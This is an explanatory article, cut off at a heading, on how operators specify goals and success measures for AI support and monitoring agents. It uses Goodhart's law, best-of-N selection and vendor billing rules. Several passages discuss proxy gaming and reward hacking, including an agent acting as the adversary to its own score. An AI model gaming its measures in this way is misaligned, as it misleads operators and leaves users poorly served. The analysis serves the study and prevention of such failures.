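# Specifying the Goals and Performance Measures of Deployed AI Agents

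## What a goal, a performance measure and a proxy are

A task agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to get something done for someone. It may send messages or alerts, or call other software, for example to look up or change a booking. A conversational agent works through dialogue with a user, such as an airline's agent that answers passengers' typed questions. A monitoring agent watches a source that keeps changing, such as a mailbox or a price, and acts when a certain condition is met.

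The organisation that deploys the agent is its operator. Before launch, the operator has to decide what the agent is for and which numbers will show that it is working. These are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse. For example, an airline may want its agent to get stranded passengers home but count the chats it closes, which it can do without getting anyone home.

### An agent and its score

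The usual vocabulary comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which defines an agent as anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it. A table that lists an action for every possible history of perceptions describes the agent's behaviour from the outside. Judging whether that behaviour is good also requires a performance measure, which is a rule that scores how well the agent did.

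In Russell and Norvig's account, outside observers set this rule and apply it. An agent can do well by a rule that appears nowhere in its program, as a calculator's square-root function does. Russell and Norvig also argue against letting the agent judge its own performance, because it might be wrong about how well it did. A reasonable modern example is a support agent that ends every chat with "your problem is now solved".

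*Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner scores it on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In the 1995 edition, the robot gets a high score by bringing in a fresh load of dirt every morning. In a later edition, it cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. The better measure gives a point for each clean square at each moment.

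The textbook leaves out the arithmetic. In this example, a floor has two dirty squares, and a robot performs 1,000 actions, one per time step. Clean squares stay clean unless the robot dumps dirt on them, and the owner counts the clean squares after each action.

| What the robot does | Loads of dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then does no more | 2 | 1,998 |
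| Cleans one square, dumps the dirt, cleans it again, and so on | 500 | 500 |

The two measures rank the robots in opposite orders, each by a very large margin. From this case, Russell and Norvig draw the general rule that designers should score what they want to be true of the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave.

Another possible fix, presented to students in University of Washington course slides in 2024, is to keep counting the dirt collected but add a large penalty for dumping it. This discourages the robot from dumping dirt to collect it again, but a robot that props the front door open on a windy day would still score very well because more dirt would blow in for it to collect.

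According to a footnote in the 1995 edition, the owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but the weight of the dirt is easier to determine. The timing of the measurement also matters. An owner who checks only the first hour will favour robots that start fast and then stop. Even the clean-floor score cannot distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans intensely but takes long breaks, if their average scores are the same.

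### Purpose, specification, measure, proxy

Two invented examples help distinguish the terms. In the first, an airline deploys a support agent for passengers whose flights it has cancelled. The agent can read bookings, rebook, issue refunds and pass the chat to a member of staff. In the second, a software company sells an agent that watches a customer's mailbox and sends a phone alert when an urgent message arrives.

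| | Flight agent | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Passengers reach their destination or get their money back, at a tolerable cost to the airline | The user learns of urgent messages in time to act |
| Goal specification | A prompt: offer the next available seat or a refund, follow the fare rules, pass disputes to staff | An instruction: "Alert me if anything urgent comes in" |
| Performance measure | Share of cancelled bookings that end in a permitted rebooking or refund within 24 hours | Share of urgent messages, as the user later labels them, that led to an alert within ten minutes |
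| Proxy metric | Share of chats that end without a human | Share of alerts that the user opens |

The purpose is what somebody actually wants, and often nobody has written it down. The goal specification is the written statement, in a prompt, policy, contract or reward, of what the agent is to achieve and within which limits. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a case where the two differ. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was worried about machines too fast to interrupt, and wrote that with those we had better be sure that we have put in the purpose we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

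People use a specification to tell the agent what to do and a performance measure to judge how well it did. The measure has to be far more exact than the prompt. *Setting and Measuring Goals* (2024), a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, offers a good test of a measure, which is whether a developer could use it to convince a judge that the system met its target, with an independent party recomputing the number. "Customer satisfaction" fails that test. The chapter's own version would pass, or come close: the average rating, from one to five stars, in a survey emailed each month to a random five per cent of subscribers.

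A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because it is available and because they expect it to move with the thing that matters. The same chapter gives the example of using the number of messages clients exchange with a chatbot as a proxy for their satisfaction. The count is already in the logs, but a long chat may mean an engaged client or a furious one. The chapter calls the temptation to rely on whatever is easy to measure the streetlight effect, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is there.

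Proxy and performance measure are roles, and one number can fill both. The number of chats that end without a human is a proxy when a manager just looks at it on a dashboard. Once the airline grades the agent on it, it is also the agent's performance measure, but the number itself is no better than before. Collecting more data doesn't improve it much either, because that tends to average out random noise but not systematic errors, such as counting expired subscriptions as revenue.

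### Whose purpose

So far "the purpose" has been singular, but an agent can have more than one. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter mentions a program that scans online news and shows its customers the interesting items. In the later edition, the program also sells advertising space to generate revenue, so it no longer serves only its customers.

*Setting and Measuring Goals* describes such a case. A marketing company licenses a legal chatbot to law firms for use on their websites. The company wants licence fees, the lawyers want new clients, and the visitors want their legal questions answered. A better language model might answer more of those questions, which would please the visitors but leave the lawyers with fewer clients. An adequate chatbot that stops answering early and suggests a meeting with an attorney may therefore suit the law firms that pay for it. The chatbot also affects judges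 and defendants who never use it but have to face arguments prepared with its help.

The flight agent's operator wants to limit spending on seats and staff, the passenger wants to reach their destination, and other passengers want the same last seat. The mailbox company wants renewals, and its customer wants to be interrupted only for good reason, while people who write to that customer mostly want their own messages to count as urgent. User welfare means how well the agent serves the user's interests over time, which can differ from how satisfied the user feels when the chat ends.

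### One episode, several scores

Here is an episode for the flight agent. A passenger has a Friday flight from Lisbon to Oslo, for a wedding at noon on Saturday. The airline cancels it. The agent offers her a seat on Saturday evening or a refund; she takes the refund and leaves five stars. Then she pays 340 euros more than the refund for a Friday seat on another airline. The fare rules entitled her to that seat free of charge, but the agent never brought it up. On Monday she writes in to claim the difference. Four plausible measures give these results:

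- Containment, which counts a conversation that ends without passing to a human: success.
- The passenger's rating: five out of five.
- An end-state check, which looks at the final condition of the records (here, whether the booking ended in a permitted rebooking or refund): success.
- No further contact about the same booking within seven days: failure.

None of the four measures includes the 340 euros. If the agent had passed her to a member of staff who knew the rule, she would have flown for free, but the containment figure would have gone down. In customer support, a conversation that counts as solved is called a "resolution". Whether this chat was one depends on whose counting rule applies.

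The mailbox agent is easier to judge over a month than over one message. Suppose 2,000 messages arrive, and the user would call four of them urgent. The agent sends ten alerts, three of them for urgent messages, each within a minute. That makes seven false alarms (alerts when the condition did not hold) and one missed event (no alert when it did). The missed message was from a hospital, offering an earlier operation date to the first patient to reply. The agent's speed is excellent, and it sorted 1,992 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 99.6 per cent. But it caught only three of the four urgent messages, and only three of its ten alerts were worth the interruption. Because urgent messages are so rare, an agent that never sent an alert would have sorted 1,996 messages correctly, or 99.8 per cent.

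### Outcomes and steps

The end-state check in the wedding episode is a form of outcome scoring, which assesses only the final result and not how the agent reached it. Step scoring assesses the individual actions in the log, for example by checking whether the agent confirmed the passenger's identity, quoted the fare rule correctly, and offered every option the rule allows. The last of these checks would have caught the missing offer.

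Russell and Norvig favour performance measures based on outcomes, and their example of the dung beetle supports this advice. If the beetle loses its ball of dung on the way back to the nest, it carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it. The beetle would get full marks on a checklist of steps, even though the entrance is still open.

Scoring an agent by outcomes can reward or penalize it for luck. Russell and Norvig describe a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls from an airliner and hits him. His decision to cross was sound despite the outcome. An agent that guesses at a fare rule and happens to be right gets a good outcome from a poor decision. Luck matters less over thousands of episodes, but a reviewer handling a single complaint has to look at the steps the agent took.

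Some steps also matter in themselves. If the flight agent reads one passenger's address out to another, both bookings can still be correct. Russell and Norvig's performance measure scores the whole sequence of states that the environment passes through, so it can penalize the leak. A check of only the final state would miss it. For a support agent, it therefore seems sensible to score outcomes first and add a short list of steps that are unacceptable whatever the outcome.

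### Before release and during use

The timing of a measurement matters as much as what the operator measures. Before release, testers write the cases themselves, so they know the right answers and can run the same case on two versions of the agent. For example, a tester can put 50 urgent messages in a dummy mailbox and count the alerts. But real mail may look nothing like the messages the testers invented.

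Once an agent is in use, it handles real cases, but the operator mostly lacks the right answers to check it against. The operator has only telemetry, the data that a running system logs about its own use, and whatever users choose to report. The mailbox agent's false alarms show up at once, since the user sees each one and can dismiss it. A missed event leaves no mark in the log, because the agent treated it as an ordinary message. The user may find it a week later, or never. The flight agent's log similarly ends with the chat, so it doesn't show whether the user reached Oslo.

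### Goodhart's law

Weighing dirt is a tolerable way to judge cleaners as long as none of them is trying to increase the weight. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem with measures of money. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, describes how central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

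At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, and he acknowledges that it was based on limited empirical observation. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, later gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with identifying the problem before Goodhart, and independently of him.

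Strathern's popular wording of Goodhart's law is stronger than the original. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that tends to weaken under pressure, while Strathern's sentence reads as a claim about every target. Neither wording specifies how fast a measure degrades or how much pressure it takes, so formal work on proxies is needed to answer those questions.

Goodhart also identified two ways the collapse can happen, and people usually remember only the first. The first is that the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target. The second is that the authorities who set the target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation they can plainly see. An airline that has promised its board a containment figure has the same incentive.

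*Setting and Measuring Goals* advises teams to avoid using measures as incentives. That is sensible for staff but hard to follow for an AI agent, because an operator who keeps whichever version scores best is applying the same pressure as an incentive would. Pressure can also come from outside. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model people who know how a prediction system weighs its inputs and spend some effort or money to manipulate them. A sender can manipulate the mailbox agent with almost no effort or expense by typing "URGENT" in the subject line.

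## Theory: why a measure stops tracking its purpose when it is optimised

Optimising a measure means repeatedly changing something, or choosing among alternatives, to raise the measure. An airline optimises containment, the share of chats handled without a human agent, if it writes many prompts for its flight agent and keeps the one with the highest containment. A developer optimises it more strongly by training the underlying model on the score. The effect on passengers depends mainly on why the score and the purpose differed, and theorists have modelled several reasons.

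### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, building on Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. All four could affect the flight agent.

**Regressional** failure occurs because an imperfect proxy contains noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing favourable noise. Suppose the airline tries 100 prompts for a week each and keeps the one with the best average rating. The winner is probably a good prompt, but it was probably also tested in an easy week.

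**Extremal** failure occurs when the relationship between a measure and its purpose holds over the ordinary range but not outside it. Suppose the airline's chats normally run from five to twenty messages, and the shorter ones tend to be those where the agent solved the problem. The airline rewards brevity until its chats last two messages. The airline had no earlier chats that short, and in most of them the agent brushes the customer off. This can happen because analysts fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary cases, or because the extreme cases work differently. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

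In the **causal** case, the operator changes something that moved with the goal but didn't produce it. Passengers seldom ask for staff once the agent has solved their problem, so containment and good service tend to go together. If the airline removes the button for calling staff, containment rises but service doesn't improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score other models' answers, describes a subtler case. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to score long answers higher. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers of the same quality.

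**Adversarial** failure happens when somebody with different goals acts on the measure. A vendor that earns a fee per closed chat might split one rebooking into three chats. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The agent can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because its models were too weak to manipulate their scores. That was reasonable in 2022, but it isn't safe to assume the same of the models of 2026.

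*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart described a relationship breaking down, whereas noise leaves the relationship unchanged and only makes the top-scoring option look better than it is.

### Picking the best of a hundred

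A simple model of the regressional variant gives each version of the agent a true value V and a measurement error E, which are independent standard normal variables (mean zero, standard deviation one). The airline sees only the proxy U = V + E. The correlation between U and V is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The airline tests 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest U. The variances of V and E add to 2, so U has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal is about 2.51 on average, so the chosen version scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average. V and E have the same distribution and count equally in U, so on average each contributes half of any given total, which makes the chosen version's true value about 1.77.

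| Versions tested | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the airline could select on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and true value widens as the airline tests more versions, but the true value also keeps rising, so selecting harder is wasteful here and never harmful. The gains also come slowly, because the expected maximum of n standard normals is at most √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyse this kind of selection.

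Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give a more general formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the share of a very high score that is true value approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half. If the error is all sampling noise and the airline runs each trial four times as long, b falls to 0.25 and the share rises to 0.8. The best of 100 versions then has a true value of about 2.24, nearly as good as the best of 1,000 under the short trials, with two-fifths as much testing.

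*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, suggests that regressional failure is the easiest variant to address, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the correction halves every score, so the same version wins. If some scores were noisier than others, the correction could change the winner. A version that scored 3 in a short trial with error variance 4 has an expected value of 3/5 = 0.6, while one that scored 2 with error variance 1 has an expected value of 1. This is compatible with Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, because the correction predicts the shortfall but the airline still ends up with 1.77 instead of 2.51.

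### Errors with heavier tails

All of this assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely enormous. Enormous errors are much more common when the distribution has a heavy tail. For example, a logging fault might count every timed-out chat as solved and give one version a very high score. The more versions the airline tests, the more likely it is to pick one with such a fault.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how the tail of the error distribution affects best-of-N selection, in which a language model produces N candidate answers and a scoring model picks one. They assume that true value has an upper limit and that the scoring model's errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the chosen answer keeps getting better as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the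 quality of the chosen answer eventually falls back to that of one picked at random.

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score can be worse than choosing at random if the score's errors depend on the answer's true value. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen even with normally distributed errors when the worst answers have the most variable scores, because nearly all the extreme scores then belong to bad answers. In one simulated failure, the proxy's overall ranking accuracy was still 0.83, so good overall accuracy is weak evidence that a proxy is reliable among the highest scores.

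*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turn comes. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, all normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection first helps and later hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

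n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is a leading-order approximation, and a poor one for small numbers, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether a proxy fails after a few candidates or after thousands.

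Gui and colleagues tested how often this happens with real models. In pools of 32 answers per prompt, across five tasks with checkable answers, they found few tail failures, all of them in code generation. They also scored pools of 256 answers to maths problems. When the scoring models were given both the question and the answer, none made clearly less accurate selections as the pool grew. When the question was hidden, one model's selections were most accurate with four candidates and about six percentage points less accurate with 256. These results are fairly reassuring about moderate selection on checkable problems. Support chats are harder to check, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can show that selection stays safe beyond the pool's size.

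### Attributes the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that perfectly measures some of what people value and omits the rest. In the model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but limited resources mean that more of one can require less of another. A machine then maximises the proxy.

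Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, even if the score does not penalise it. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and get a higher score, so the process could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes. The total value is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each extra point of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The same arithmetic works for the flight agent. In this example, the airline measures speed and savings but not completeness (whether the agent mentions every option) or accuracy about the fare rules. No attribute can fall below zero, and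 the agent starts out careful but slow and expensive.

| Speed and savings, each | Completeness and accuracy, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the total, because the agent was too slow and expensive. Past the second row, every gain in the proxy lowers the total. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 points and lowers the total by 1.86.

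A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. It is less clear that the second holds for a support agent, which can waste a passenger's day but has limited powers to do anything worse. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes to get there, so an airline that adjusts its prompt twice a year may never get past the second row.

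### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, which critics feared teachers would neglect.

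In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and the employer can measure only task 1. If the measurement has no error and the teacher does some of each task, the best bonus rate for task 1 is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the teacher, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on it. Let B₁ and C₂₂ both be 1:

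- If the tasks don't interact (C₁₂ = 0), the bonus rate is 1, the full value of the work.
- If they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and B₂ is 1, the rate falls to 0.5.
- If they compete and B₂ is 3, the rate is −0.5. The employer should penalise a task that it wants done and can measure perfectly.
- If they support each other (C₁₂ = −0.5) and B₂ is 1, the rate rises to 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Lateness is easy to measure, but care and courtesy are not. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor has a single supply of effort to divide between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put no effort into care. A fixed fee is then best, assuming the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

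*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this line of theory to AI agents. An AI model doesn't get tired, so "effort" has to mean something else, such as the limited number of messages in a chat or examples in a training run. Tasks may or may not compete for these. Looking up the fare rule helps the flight agent make a permitted booking, which the airline measures, and give sound advice, which it doesn't, so strong rewards for correct bookings might improve both. Rewards for short chats, however, discourage the agent from explaining the options. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is probably to let the model follow its prompt without using a score to select or train it.

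Holmstrom and Milgrom also find an alternative to weaker rewards, which is for an employer to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, then reward the first job more strongly. An airline could assign booking changes to an agent under strict end-state checks, and disputes to staff who are not judged by volume.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

Heavy use does not always mean that users are happy, though operators often take it as a sign that they are. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even an operator that cares only about its users' welfare. In their model of post or video feeds, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and only the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants.

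While system 2 remains interested, each item gives the user an average value v, at a cost W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. System 1 is hooked by any given item with probability p, and then the user continues automatically, interested or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", as with potato chips. The expected number of items per visit is

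T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net value to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A user who expects S to be negative stays away. Here are some results for v = 2 and W = 1:

| Material | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
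| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| Just past the limit | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that sees a user's visits grow from four items to five can't tell whether the user has gained a point of value or lost one. If the operator keeps making the items more moreish, use peaks at exactly the point where the user gets nothing from a visit. Beyond that point, the user abruptly quits.

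A general-purpose chatbot that ends every reply with a tempting question could plausibly follow this pattern. The flight agent is unlikely to, since few people chat with an airline on impulse. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that use and welfare can also diverge when material takes longer to satisfy the user and each item is worth less. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. A flight agent that asks for the name, date and booking number in three separate messages has the same fault.

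The model leaves out habit formation and assumes that users accurately predict how much a visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate the pull of a service would keep returning past the limit, so the sudden exit that warns the operator might never happen.

### When a proxy is good enough

Proxies can still be useful despite these results. True value rose throughout the best-of-n example, and the flight agent improved from 16 to 20 before its proxy became misleading. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this, which it calls Goldilocks' law. Under its assumptions, even a very incomplete description of the true goal can yield a proxy that improves on current performance, if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. Under the same assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the description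 is astronomically long. An operator who upgrades the model behind an agent should therefore recheck the agent's measures, even if the measures haven't changed.

Limited optimisation can also mean staying close to familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under existing behaviour, and derives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that depends on how far the new behaviour departs from the old. In a traffic simulation, the optimised cars stopped indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do, so data on human drivers could not have shown that the proxy would fail there. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), defines failure as the optimised system earning less true reward than the one it started from. The airline can apply that test by comparing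 passengers' outcomes under the new agent and the old one.

The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the most severe failures for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Training on the same rewards can still produce those failures, even with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

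Omitted attributes do less damage if they can't fall far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in true value. In the flight example, though, freezing completeness and accuracy at 7 would use up the resources needed to improve anything else. A minimum of 5 for each would work better, because the agent would then stop at the best total, 20. One such minimum is a rule that the agent must always list every option the fare rules allow. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly find that engagement is a nearly ideal proxy if no material is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

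Another option is to revise the measure as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained by devoting slightly more of the limited resource to it. In the flight example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start, speed has a sensitivity of 0.5 and accuracy about 0.07, so speed is the right thing to measure. At the second row, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the airline should stop. By the third row, speed has a sensitivity of about 0.07 and accuracy 0.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that measuring whichever attributes are currently most sensitive guarantees improvement, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the frequency of reviews. This is hard to do because the reviewer has to know the sensitivities of attributes that nobody routinely measures.

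A proxy can be better to learn from than the real goal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses training in which an agent imitates the actions that led to success. The improvement from using a proxy, divided by the improvement from using the true measure, equals the ratio of their relative variation across actions multiplied by their correlation. If the proxy's relative variation is twice as large and the correlation is 0.6, the agent improves 1.2 times as much as it would with the true measure. Whether a passenger reaches a wedding depends heavily on weather and free seats, so it may be weak evidence of which reply was best. Operators face the same trade-off between variation and correlation when they use short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes.

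The main weakness of this defence is that an operator rarely knows which conditions it is in. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on optimisation for that reason. Gui and colleagues offer a more targeted check, which is to see whether the true results for the highest-scoring cases are worse than average. If they are, the operator should select less aggressively and confirm on separate data that this helps. For the airline, this check would mean phoning some of the passengers whose chats scored best, such as the wedding guest from Lisbon who left five stars.

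## Specifications, contracts and surveys: how success measures are chosen

An airline that buys its support agent from a software vendor may also get a performance measure from that vendor. Several vendors now charge for each conversation their agent resolves, so they have to state exactly when a conversation counts as resolved. These billing rules are public, while operators rarely publish the measures they use internally.

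### When silence counts as success

A customer who reads an answer and leaves without replying is hard for a billing rule to classify, because they may have got what they needed or may have given up. Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce, which all sell support agents, each count at least some of these departures as successes.

Intercom's agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer answers Fin with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, Fin's pricing rules count a resolution as assumed after 24 hours of silence. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the chat to staff.

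Two of Intercom's exceptions favour the operator. Intercom doesn't count a customer's silence after a clarifying question from Fin as a resolution, and it deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation. A third exception favours Intercom. Normally there is no charge when a customer asks for a human, but some operators have Fin collect a few details before it hands over. If the customer asks for a human and then stops replying while Fin is collecting those details, Intercom treats the conversation as resolved and bills for it.

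Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, read the conversation and decide whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If the conversation passes, it becomes a "verified resolution" and counts against the operator's allowance. If it fails, Zendesk labels it a "contained resolution" and doesn't count it. Zendesk introduced these tiers in May 2026. The software company Atlassian has a similar rule for its own agent. Its *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff to a human and a favourable verdict from an LLM judge.

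Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, which it launched in July 2026. Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president for the product, gave Martin the formal definition of a resolution in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The chat must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either never have gone to a human or have given explicitly positive final feedback. If a customer gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a human, the chat counts as resolved once the session passes its time limit of two hours for messaging or ten minutes for voice.

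This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's definition, Salesforce waives the charge only if an unhappy customer leaves negative feedback or asks for a human. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

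### One hundred conversations under four rules

To see the effect of these differences, suppose the airline's flight agent has 100 conversations, and somebody later phones every passenger to find out what happened. The table shows how many conversations count as successes under each vendor's rule and under plain containment, which requires only that no human took part.

| What happened | Chats | Containment | Salesforce | Fin | Zendesk, verified | Solved by the agent |
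|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger says the answer helped, and it did | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Passenger leaves silently, problem solved | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| Passenger leaves silently, problem not solved | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Passenger leaves silently, returns to the same chat after 30 hours and asks for staff | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent asks a question, passenger never replies | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
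| Passenger says hello and leaves | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger asks for a human and gets one | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent collects details and passes the chat to staff, as the airline instructed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **79** | **75** | **60** | **52** | **45** |

The example assumes that every chat except the hellos has more than two turns and that nobody leaves negative feedback. It also assumes that the airline records containment when a chat first goes quiet and that, for Salesforce, a passenger who returns after 30 hours starts a new session and the first charge stands. The LLM judge's mistakes are also invented. It rejects three good answers, and it accepts ten bad ones because a confident misreading of the fare rules can look just like a correct one.

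So the airline could truthfully report a success rate of 79, 75, 60 or 52 per cent for an agent that solved 45 per cent of its passengers' problems. Counting only confirmed resolutions would give 20 per cent, which is too low because satisfied passengers also leave without saying anything.

Most of the remaining error comes from the 40 passengers who got an answer, said nothing and never returned to the chat. The agent had helped 25 of them. Waiting longer wouldn't distinguish these 25 from the other 15, and an LLM judge can do so only where the transcript shows a fault.

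Intercom's deduction for returning customers also misses anyone who comes back outside the original conversation, as evidueMaker (2026) pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a thread on Intercom's user forum. For example, if the wedding guest from Lisbon used email when she wrote in on Monday to claim her 340 euros, Fin's resolution would still count.

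Nobody in the thread had a rate for this. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling. In most of those, the participant thought Fin had answered well but the customer had ignored or disliked the answer. Another had occasionally seen Fin "resolve" a chat while the customer was clearly struggling, and blamed the configuration. These accounts are anecdotal, and some posters were building products to audit support chats. One of them, evidueMaker, disclosed this.

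One workable check suggested in the thread is for the operator to export the resolved chats, match them by customer against emails, calls and new chats over the next 72 hours or seven days, and read a sample to see which contacts concern the same problem. Another participant suggested comparing the agent's promises with the billing records, because a customer who is told a refund is on its way may leave happy even if the refund never went through. None of the three billing definitions includes an end-state check like this.

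### Paying by the outcome

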